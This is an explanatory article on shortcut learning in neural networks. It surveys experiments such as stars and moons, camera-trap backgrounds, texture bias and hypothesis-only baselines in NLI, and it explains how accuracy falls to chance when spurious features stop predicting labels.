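# Shortcut Learning: Why Neural Networks Trained on Biased Data Can Fall to Chance on New Data

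## What a shortcut is, and why accuracy falls to chance

Shortcut learning is a failure of machine learning in which a system solves its training task using a feature that merely accompanies the right answer, then fails on data where the two no longer occur together. If the training photographs show cows mostly on grass, an image classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will often fail to recognize a cow on a beach. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) used this term to group failures that researchers had discussed separately as dataset bias, covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand human speech but was reacting to the questioner's face.

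The failure starts from the way people train such systems. A classifier is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, which takes an input, say an image, and returns one of k labels. In supervised training an engineer collects examples with known labels, and an algorithm (nearly always some form of gradient descent) changes the weights in small steps so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on an example. Ordinary training minimises the average over all n training examples,

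average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where f(x) is the classifier's output for input x and y is the correct label. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula contains outputs and labels and nothing about the route from input to output, so two classifiers that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, however differently they arrive at them.

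The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the running example of a classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. The classifier receives photographs and labels but is not told what makes a bird a waterbird. The bird's appearance is the core feature, the property of the input that the designers intend the network to use. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the designers want the network to work. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works on data like the training data and fails on data without the bias.

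Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. According to the survey, if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious. Some spurious features come from real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds living near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, or when each hospital's X-rays show its own metal marker.

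The bias strength of a training set is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. These examples form the majority groups (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the rest form the minority groups.

Engineers test a trained classifier on examples it wasn't trained on, usually a random sample held out from the same collection as the training data. This is called an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test because the test and training examples come from the same distribution. The test set therefore shares any bias in the collection. If the bird matches the background in 95% of the training photographs, it also does in about 95% of the test photographs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different distribution. In a randomised OOD test, the spurious feature is independent of the label, and in a reversed one it mostly indicates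 the wrong label.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small example. They drew 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appeared at random places within the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons within the top left and bottom right. They trained a fully connected network (every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before) with three layers of 1,024 units for five passes through these images. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also did well on new images that followed the same placement. Its accuracy fell to 51.0% on 2,000 new images in which the shapes could appear anywhere. Guessing on 2,000 images scores within about one percentage point of 50% roughly two times in three, so 51.0% is indistinguishable from guessing.

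The network had sorted the images by location. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can do this with positive weights on two quarters of the canvas and negative weights on the other two, whatever the shape. Recognising a star at any position requires a much more complex decision boundary, and networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simpler one, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

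The researchers used the example to sort decision rules into nested classes. The widest class holds all possible rules, including useless ones such as "answer star whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because both shapes contain white pixels. The next class holds the training solutions, which classify the training images correctly. Some of these also solve the i.i.d. test. The intended solution is one of them, and it also works in OOD tests. At least three rules solve the i.i.d. test in this example. One uses shape, one uses location, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars.

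Neither the training data nor an i.i.d. test can distinguish these three rules. In *Shortcuts*, an essay for a general audience in The Gradient, three of the same researchers wrote that the experiment's most important lesson is that location and shape are both valid solutions under the training setup. Shape is the right answer only because the people who drew the images expected the network to use it.

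A test that randomises one feature can only rule out shortcuts that rely on that feature. The same team trained a second network on the same images, a convolutional one, which slides small filters across the image and averages their responses over all positions before the final step. It scored 100% on the training images and 100% on images with the shapes in random locations, so it cannot have depended on location. But it may have counted white pixels instead of recognising shapes. The description of the experiment mentions no change in the shapes' size, and a network that averages filter responses over a whole image can easily measure how much of it is white. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the sizes would defeat a counting rule.

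### Shortcuts, overfitting and the trouble with definitions

Shortcuts and overfitting both produce a network that does well in training and badly afterwards. An overfitted rule already fails on new images from the same source (the i.i.d. test), whereas a shortcut still works on them. The extreme case of overfitting is a network trained on randomly assigned labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work showing that large convolutional networks can memorise such labels without a single error. These networks score at chance on the i.i.d. test because there is no rule to carry over to new examples. More data of the same kind helps against memorisation but does little against a shortcut, because the new examples have the same bias. Geirhos and colleagues stress that large datasets have shortcut opportunities too.

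A network can learn a shortcut and also memorise the exceptions to it. When the bias strength is 100%, as with the stars and moons, the shortcut and the intended rule give the same loss. At 95%, the minority examples contradict the shortcut, but they make up only a twentieth of the examples averaged in the loss, and a large enough network can fit them one by one. According to the survey, overparameterised networks, which have far more weights than the task needs, may memorise the examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the core feature. Training accuracy is then 100%, which does not show that the network classifies new photographs by their background.

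Researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues count three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on i.i.d. data but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition starts from pairs of inputs on which two features conflict. For example, if one star is at the top left and another at the top right, a network that uses shape gives them the same label, while a network that uses location gives them different labels. For a star and a moon in the same place, the reverse is true. Averaging over such pairs gives a score of 0 for a network that sorts perfectly by shape and 1 for a network that sorts by location alone.

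This definition usefully treats a shortcut as a property of a particular network rather than of a dataset, but it is very broad. According to one of the paper's theorems, whenever a core feature exists and a network's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, some feature counts as a shortcut for that network. The term therefore covers both ordinary mistakes and biased rules.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a spurious feature carries information about the label during training that the core feature lacks, and carries none in deployment. This definition suits data in which the core feature is noisy. Taken literally, it excludes the stars and moons example, where shape already determines every label and location adds no information. The looser definition, a rule that works with the bias and fails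 without it, covers both cases.

### The arithmetic

A rule that uses only the spurious feature, and predicts the label that usually accompanies it, is right exactly when feature and label agree. Its accuracy on any test therefore equals the rate of agreement in that test, regardless of the network's size or how long it was trained. At a bias strength of 95%, the rule scores 95% on the i.i.d. test. On a randomised test with k equally common classes, feature and label agree with probability 1/k, so the rule scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. This is chance accuracy, the score expected from guessing. If a reversed test lowers the agreement to 5%, the rule scores 5%, well below chance.

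The condition that the classes are equally common matters. Suppose 90% of the patients in a test are healthy, and the spurious feature points to "healthy" 90% of the time, independently of who is ill. The feature then matches the label on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of inputs. A rule that follows the feature therefore scores 82%, which looks respectable but is no better than guessing "healthy" at random 90% of the time.

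Many networks rely only partly on the spurious feature. Suppose a network follows that feature on 60% of inputs and applies a core rule that is 90% accurate to the other 40%. On a randomised two-class test, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66%. The table compares this network with the two pure rules for a bias strength of 95%.

| Rule | I.i.d. test (95% agreement) | Randomised, two classes | Randomised, ten classes | Reversed (5% agreement) |
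|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only | 95% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Spurious feature on 60% of inputs, core rule on 40% | 93% | 66% | 42% | 39% |
| Core rule only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The rules' order in the i.i.d. column is the reverse of their order once the bias is gone, so an engineer who picks the best scorer picks the rule that will then do worst. ERM has the same problem, which Tanaka and colleagues illustrate with a small diagram. One boundary misclassifies two training points but classifies every point of a reversed test correctly, while another fits the training points perfectly but misclassifies every test point.

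With some care, the same calculation can be reversed to estimate the share of reliance from test scores. A score of 66% alone is ambiguous, because a network that doesn't use the spurious feature but is poor at the task could score the same. The drop between two tests is more informative. If the core rule works equally well on both, its contribution cancels, and the drop equals the share of reliance times the change in agreement. Here the drop is 93 − 66 = 27 points and the agreement changes by 95 − 50 = 45 points, so 27/45 recovers the 60%. This assumes that the network follows the spurious feature on a random 60% of inputs. Real networks combine features within a single input, so the share is best treated as a summary of behaviour.

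Average accuracy also hides which examples the network gets wrong. The mixed network gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of the majority examples right but only 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of the minority examples, yet its overall accuracy on the i.i.d. test is 93%. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature that the network handles worst. A network that uses only the shortcut has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

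The screening step in *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses the same part of the data. It takes texts that contain a suspected cue but whose true label differs from the one the cue usually accompanies, and measures how often the classifier still predicts the cue's usual label. It compares this rate with the rate on texts that lack the cue, because a weak classifier will sometimes predict that label regardless of the cue.

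Much of the experimental work uses Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with an added colour bias. In the version described in *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), each digit has a typical colour in the training images, while the test images are coloured at random. The strength of the bias is the percentage of training images in which the digit has its typical colour. *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) uses biases from 95% to 99.5%. *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (2023) uses biases from 99% to 99.9%, with a test set in which colour and digit match 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance for ten digits. At 99.9%, only about 60 of the 60,000 training images have a colour that doesn't match their digit.

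Networks can rely partly on colour in this set too. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) reports results for a plain network on a reduced version of the set. The network scored 39.47% when 1% of the training images broke the colour rule, 43.66% at 2% and 58.74% at 5%. If the test colours were random, as is customary, a rule that used only colour would have scored 10%, so the network did better than that rule even with very few counterexamples to learn from.

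The clearest below-chance scores come from Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. They placed a red and a green block on a black image and trained small convolutional networks to tell which was on the left. In the training images, one order appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A network without padding (the border of extra pixels that engineers usually add around an image) scored 100.0% on test images with the same placement and 0.2% when the placement was swapped. A network with the common zero padding scored 99.8% and 8.4%. If location matched the class throughout training, the calculation above gives a reliance on location of about 91% for the second network.

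These results also show that a convolutional network can take the location shortcut, although Geirhos and colleagues had written in a footnote that its design prevented this. It can do so because filters behave differently where they meet the edge of the image, and in a deep network this effect reaches far inwards. According to *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), zero padding gives networks more information about absolute position than other common kinds of padding, and this information can survive even the final averaging step. The architecture therefore did not guarantee the convolutional network's perfect score on randomly placed stars and moons.

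### What a chance score proves

A score of 51% on a randomised test can have causes other than a shortcut. Altering the spurious feature may also damage the core feature. For example, if a bird is cut out badly and pasted onto a new background, the network may fail because the bird is no longer recognisable. The test images may also look so different from the training images that the network gives nearly all of them the same label, which yields about 50% accuracy when the two classes are equal in size. A chance score therefore supports the claim that the network relies solely on the shortcut only if the core feature is still recognisable in the test data.

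A reversed test gives clearer evidence on this point, because a network that was only guessing would score about 50% over a thousand images, not 0.2%. Kayhan and van Gemert also trained two more networks on the same biased images, handling the borders so that location left no trace. These networks scored 73.7% and 89.7%, each with identical results on the original and swapped placements. The swapped images therefore still showed the order of the colours, and a network could learn that order from the biased training set.

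The second condition, which experimenters neglect more often, is that the same network must be able to learn the core feature when the spurious feature is absent. If it can't, it may have relied on the shortcut only because it had no alternative, and the result is not evidence about training in which the network could learn either rule. The star-and-moon experiment is incomplete by this standard, because Geirhos and colleagues report no run in which the fully connected network trained on shapes at random locations. Perhaps 4,000 images are too few for such a network to learn a star at any position. The convolutional network's success shows that a different design could find a rule that ignores location, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, given the white pixels.

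Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, test whether a network relies on a suspected feature alone. They randomise a feature by replacing its value in one example with its value from another example drawn at random, so that the feature keeps its usual range and loses only its link to the label. The network relies on the suspected feature alone if randomising that feature reduces accuracy to 50% and makes the raw output scores look like the old ones shuffled between the two classes, while randomising everything else leaves accuracy and scores unchanged. The second result is the stronger evidence that unfamiliar images don't explain the fall in accuracy, because odd combinations of features would also disrupt a fragile network's output when everything else is randomised. They also chose harder features that gradient descent learns quickly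 in practice, which largely satisfies the second condition.

Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical function, given summary statistics of the function's values. Both algorithms use only the order of the values, so stretching the values with any strictly increasing transformation changes many of the statistics but leaves the algorithms' relative performance unchanged. A model trained on all the statistics reached an R² of 0.85 on the original functions and 0.23 on the stretched ones (R² is the share of variation that the predictions explain, and always predicting the average scores 0). A model trained only on statistics that stretching cannot alter reached 0.45 on both. The first model therefore did much worse on the stretched functions than the available information allowed.

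A chance score describes a network's answers but does not show what its inner layers contain. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, using images in which the three properties were unrelated. The networks learned all three tasks. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a simple linear classifier to read the other two properties from the upper layers. The classifier did better than chance, but worse than when it used the layers of an untrained network. A network that drops to 50% when colour is random may therefore still represent shape in its layers but not use it in its final step.

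## Early warnings and hidden cues in image recognition, to 2019

Psychologists knew about the problem well before anyone trained a neural network. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped a hoof to answer questions about arithmetic and the calendar. A commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, concluded in 1904 that no tricks were involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer, both of which had always been true at the exhibitions. Hans needed both to answer reliably. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Pfungst showed in 1907 that questioners grew tense as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which gave him a cue to stop.

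The commission had looked for fraud, but there was none. More exhibitions of the same kind would not have revealed the cues, because Hans could see a questioner who knew the answer in every one. Pfungst used blinkers and questioners who did not know the answer, which worked like an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Some critics say he never managed the equivalent of a reversed test, in which he would have deliberately given the cues at the wrong moment and gotten Hans to stop there.

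Hans could tell from posture when to stop, so he had little reason to learn arithmetic. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin measured a similar effect in rats. One group first learned that a noise preceded an electric shock, and then received the noise and a light together before further shocks. When Kamin presented the light alone, these rats hardly feared it, although rats that had only received the two together did. Psychologists call this blocking. The rats learned little about the light because the noise already predicted the shock. In the standard model of blocking, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, the strength of each cue changes in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the combined prediction of all the cues present. Once the noise fully predicts the shock, that difference is zero and learning stops. Gradient descent on a linear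 predictor with squared error follows the same rule. However, Kamin chose which cue the rats learned first, while a network usually gets the core and spurious features together from the start.

The most popular warning about neural networks is a story about tanks that probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army has a network trained to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does well on photographs held back from training but fails on a new set, and someone notices that the tanks were photographed in one kind of weather and the empty woods in another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions, found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on whether the tanks stood in sunshine or under cloud, and in some the network detects the time of day or a difference in how the film was developed. In the earliest printed version in the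 collection, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus already call the story a legend, though Hubert left that word out of a book published the same year. Because of the same 1992 text, *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, abandoned the idea that it came from a widely reused dataset.

In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The related technical reports describe a preprocessing step that removes absolute brightness, which is the cue the network uses in most versions of the story. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier and had suggested from the audience that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim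 ones. According to the essay, his suggestion is the likely origin of the legend, and nobody seems to have followed it up. The essay also corrects a newer story, about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. Its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people could spot the flaw.

### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, provided the systematic evidence that the tank story lacks. They worked just before deep learning took over the field, using hand-designed image descriptors and support vector machine classifiers. They trained classifiers on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets to tell which dataset an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifiers should have done little better than guessing, which would be right 8% of the time. The best one got 39%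 right, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

Some of this is unsurprising, since one dataset held city scenes and another held single objects. They therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The datasets evidently differed in which cars they showed and how. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and many of the cars in LabelMe were partly hidden by other objects.

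In their second experiment, Torralba and Efros tested whether classifiers trained on one dataset work on others. If the classifiers do, a recognisable dataset does no harm. They trained classifiers for cars and for people on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. The tasks were classification (finding the images that contain the object) and detection (finding the object within the image). The scores are average precision, which measures how well a system ranks true examples above the rest and has a maximum of 100.

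| Task | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| Car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| Person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| Person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 |

On average, the car classifiers lost about half their score but didn't fall to chance. A random ranking would score about 5, given 50 images with cars and 1,000 without. The drop varied widely between classifiers. The car classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on its own test set and 26.7 on the other datasets, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. These individual results are hard to interpret because some test sets were much easier than others. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets (33.9) than on its own (20.7) because two of them were easy. The averages in the table don't have this problem,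 since both columns cover the same six test sets.

Some of the loss comes from training data with too little variety, rather than from shortcuts such as relying on the road to recognise a car. Torralba and Efros pointed out that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. They suspected four sources of bias: which images people select, how photographers frame them, how annotators label them, and which images a dataset includes as examples of everything else. The last, which they called negative set bias, is the closest to a shortcut, because a boat classifier can get by on detecting water unless its training set includes plenty of rivers and lakes without boats.

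To measure negative set bias, they kept each dataset's own test pictures of the object but replaced the pictures without it with a mixture from all six datasets. Detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost 15% to 22% of their score. The pictures of the object had not changed, so these detectors must have been mistaking things their own dataset had never shown for the object. Detectors trained on the other three datasets lost little or nothing, in two cases probably because the datasets were too easy.

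"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) calculated how much a training image from one dataset is worth when a detector is tested on another. For improving a car detector on PASCAL VOC, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC car. In every pairing of different datasets, an outside example was worth less than one from the test dataset. The paper concluded that using the datasets of the day for real-world tasks was "better than nothing, but not by much".

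### Did larger datasets fix it?

Over the next decade researchers built datasets of many millions of images, partly in the hope that size and variety would reduce such biases. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) again tested whether a network could tell which dataset an image came from, using YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million from the internet at large) and DataComp (a billion from a web crawl). They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of new images 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three datasets from a pool of six. A network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4% on the original three. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

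The network must have learned differences between the datasets that carry over to new images, rather than simply memorising its training images. When Liu and He split one dataset into three random parts and trained a network to tell them apart, it could memorise the training images if there were few enough, but it scored about 33%, the level of chance, on new ones. Liu and He argued that the real datasets differ at least partly in what the pictures show. When they blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours, in both training and test, accuracy mostly stayed above 75%. The learned features were also somewhat useful for recognising objects. A simple classifier built on them reached 27.7% on the thousand classes of ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for an untrained network, though standard methods of learning without labels reached 68% or more.

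Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a simpler cue in the traces left by resizing. The collections store images at different typical sizes, and shrinking or enlarging an image to the network's input size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to name the dataset. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, about half were assigned to CC. They then trained networks only on the difference between each image and a resized copy of itself, and these did slightly better (88% to 89%) than networks trained on the images themselves (84% to 87%).

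The classifier meant to measure bias in the datasets had therefore learned a shortcut itself. It is less clear how much the datasets really differ in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and the groups matched the datasets 47% of the time. They take this as near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the bias in content. But clustering groups images by whatever varies most among them, which may be whether they show indoor or outdoor scenes, so it can miss a real difference between the datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 66.9% accuracy, although traces of image size may have contributed. Liu and He's network also scored 68.4% on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, which should retain few traces of the original resizing. The 84.7% accuracy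 is therefore a poor measure of how much the contents differ, and 47% is probably too low.

Liu and He also trained networks without labels on each of six collections, a test that doesn't involve identifying which dataset an image came from, and measured each network's loss on all six. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest loss. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average loss, so variety of sources helped even without more data.

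### Familiar places

Comparisons between whole datasets change many things at once. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) changed mostly the location by using images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras, triggered by heat or motion, that biologists leave in the wild to monitor animals. At each site, the background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images taken on even-numbered days at ten of the sites, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at those sites and on images from nine new sites in the same region, with the same species.

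The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Each site has its own mix of species, so a network can use the background to guess which animal is likely at a familiar site, but not at a new one. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably didn't cause the increase in errors.

Beery and colleagues retrained the network on images cropped to a box around the animal, which removed much of the background. Errors fell to 8.14% at the familiar sites and 19.56% at the new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than twice that at familiar ones. The cropped images still contained some background, and lighting and camera type also differ between sites, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. An ordinary test on held-out days at the familiar sites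 would have missed the problem. The researchers noted that none of the earlier studies of camera trap images, one of which reported 94.9% accuracy, had tested on unseen sites.

Their paper also includes the cow photos that later became a standard example. A commercial image tagging service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) reported that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" in a new region, where species as well as backgrounds are unfamiliar. They proposed using a general animal detector and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the 2018 images to test whether a model works across regions.

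Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, and made versions of the images with the object removed or the background replaced. Networks trained on backgrounds alone scored roughly 40% to 50% on normal images, where random guessing would score 11%. The backgrounds therefore carry information about the class, but this result doesn't show that a network trained on whole images uses it.

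To measure the effect of the background, they compared two sets of images in which objects had been pasted onto new backgrounds. The backgrounds in the first set came from other images of the object's own class, and those in the second came from images of a random class. Pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background separately from that of the edges. Networks trained on whole images from the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the second set, and the worst affected fell from 76.2% to 54.2%. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost only 6 to 14 points, and neither a larger training set nor finer classes explained much of the improvement.

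These losses are small compared with the star-and-moon network's collapse. The background matches the object in every image of the first set but in only about one in nine of the second, so a network that followed only the background would have lost 89 points. By the calculation used earlier for the mixed network, a loss of 6 to 22 points corresponds to roughly 7% to 25% reliance on the background.

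Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network classify the image as the background's class. This is a worst case, in which an adversary can search through many backgrounds for one that works. But even a single background, the most effective insect one, made a network label 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

Training on images with random backgrounds reduced models' dependence on the background. Accuracy on images with randomly pasted backgrounds rose by 17.3 points, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell somewhat. This drop is to be expected, because the background is a useful clue when it matches the object.

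*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a cue that, unlike a background, was not part of the scene. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC carried a tag in a lower corner naming their source. The researchers computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's answer, and on these pictures the heatmaps highlighted the tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that pools statistics from small patches, so the case doesn't show that deep networks are especially prone to this problem. The case is more informative about benchmarks, because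 the tag appeared in both the training and test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, the dataset whose car classifiers had transferred best in Torralba and Efros's experiment.

### From superhuman to chance

The sharpest fall in accuracy in this period came from a change in image noise that people barely notice. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, to sort images into 16 everyday categories. They trained it on images with one kind of distortion and tested it on others. When the training and test images had the same kind of noise, the network beat human observers. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, but both look like television static to a person. A network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise scored at chance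 on images with uniform noise.

This result meets the two conditions for interpreting a chance score. People could still recognise the objects in the test images, and the same kind of network learned to recognise them when its training images had uniform noise. But it is an example of shortcut learning only in a loose sense. The noise was the same for all categories, so it didn't predict the label and was not a spurious feature. The network had learned to recognise objects in one kind of noise, and that skill didn't transfer to another.

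Results like these changed what researchers inferred from benchmark accuracy. In 2011 Torralba and Efros complained that almost no papers trained on one dataset and tested on another. In 2020 Xiao and colleagues opened their paper with the premise that a network may raise its test accuracy by using any correlation that holds in the test set, whether or not people would use it. High accuracy no longer counted as proof that a network recognised objects, but it was still informative. In the same paper, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone.

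### Texture or shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, proposed that networks, unlike people, were recognising objects by their surface texture. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the textures of another, to make images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22.1% of the time.

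They also repainted all of ImageNet with the textures of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The ordinary network's top-five accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among its five best guesses) was 92.9% on normal images and 16.4% on repainted ones. A network trained on the repainted images reached 79.0% on new repainted images and 82.6% on normal photographs, which it had never seen. When shape and texture conflicted, it classified by shape about 81% of the time. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but ordinary training on ImageNet had not required it.

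Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to a routine step in training. Engineers usually train the network on a random crop of each image, sometimes a very small one, to add variety. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. With less aggressive cropping and added blur, noise and colour distortion, networks classified most images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Changing the architecture or training objective had much smaller effects. Networks trained directly on conflicting images also learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. This counts against the idea that convolutional networks inherently favour texture, and suggests that the bias comes from the data as the network receives them.

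One later objection to the cue-conflict score is that it is a ratio between two cues, so a network that barely uses either can score the same as one that depends heavily on both. Another is that repainting an image may spoil the fine contours of the shape as well as replace the texture. Burgert and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell, in people and in networks. The convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning the edges and contours within small regions. Newer architectures and training methods reduced that dependence. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

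The two findings can be reconciled. If a network relies on small contours and repainting disrupts them, texture may be the best cue left. On either account, the network makes little use of global shape, the arrangement of the whole object. A network can do well on ImageNet without learning that arrangement. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built one that adds up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide and ignores where each patch lies, and it reached a top-five accuracy of 87.6%.

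## Cue words and unread inputs in language benchmarks, 2018 to 2026

A simple way to look for shortcuts in a language benchmark is to withhold part of the input. In many language tasks, the correct label depends on how two texts relate, so a classifier that receives only one of them shouldn't do much better than guessing. If it does, that text must contain cues to the label.

The best-known case is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such sentence pairs, crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Crowd workers wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses in the same way, using premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

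Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples and 53.9% of MultiNLI's, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for a baseline that always gives the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten.

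Single words often predicted the label. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions, as were 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of those of "cat". "Tall" (93%) and "because" (83%) appeared mostly in neutral hypotheses, and "instrument" (90%) mostly in entailments.

These cues come from the crowd workers' habits. A sleeping person can't be doing most of the things that people photograph, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any caption, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example paired two dogs running through a field with "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest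 signs of entailment in SNLI. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

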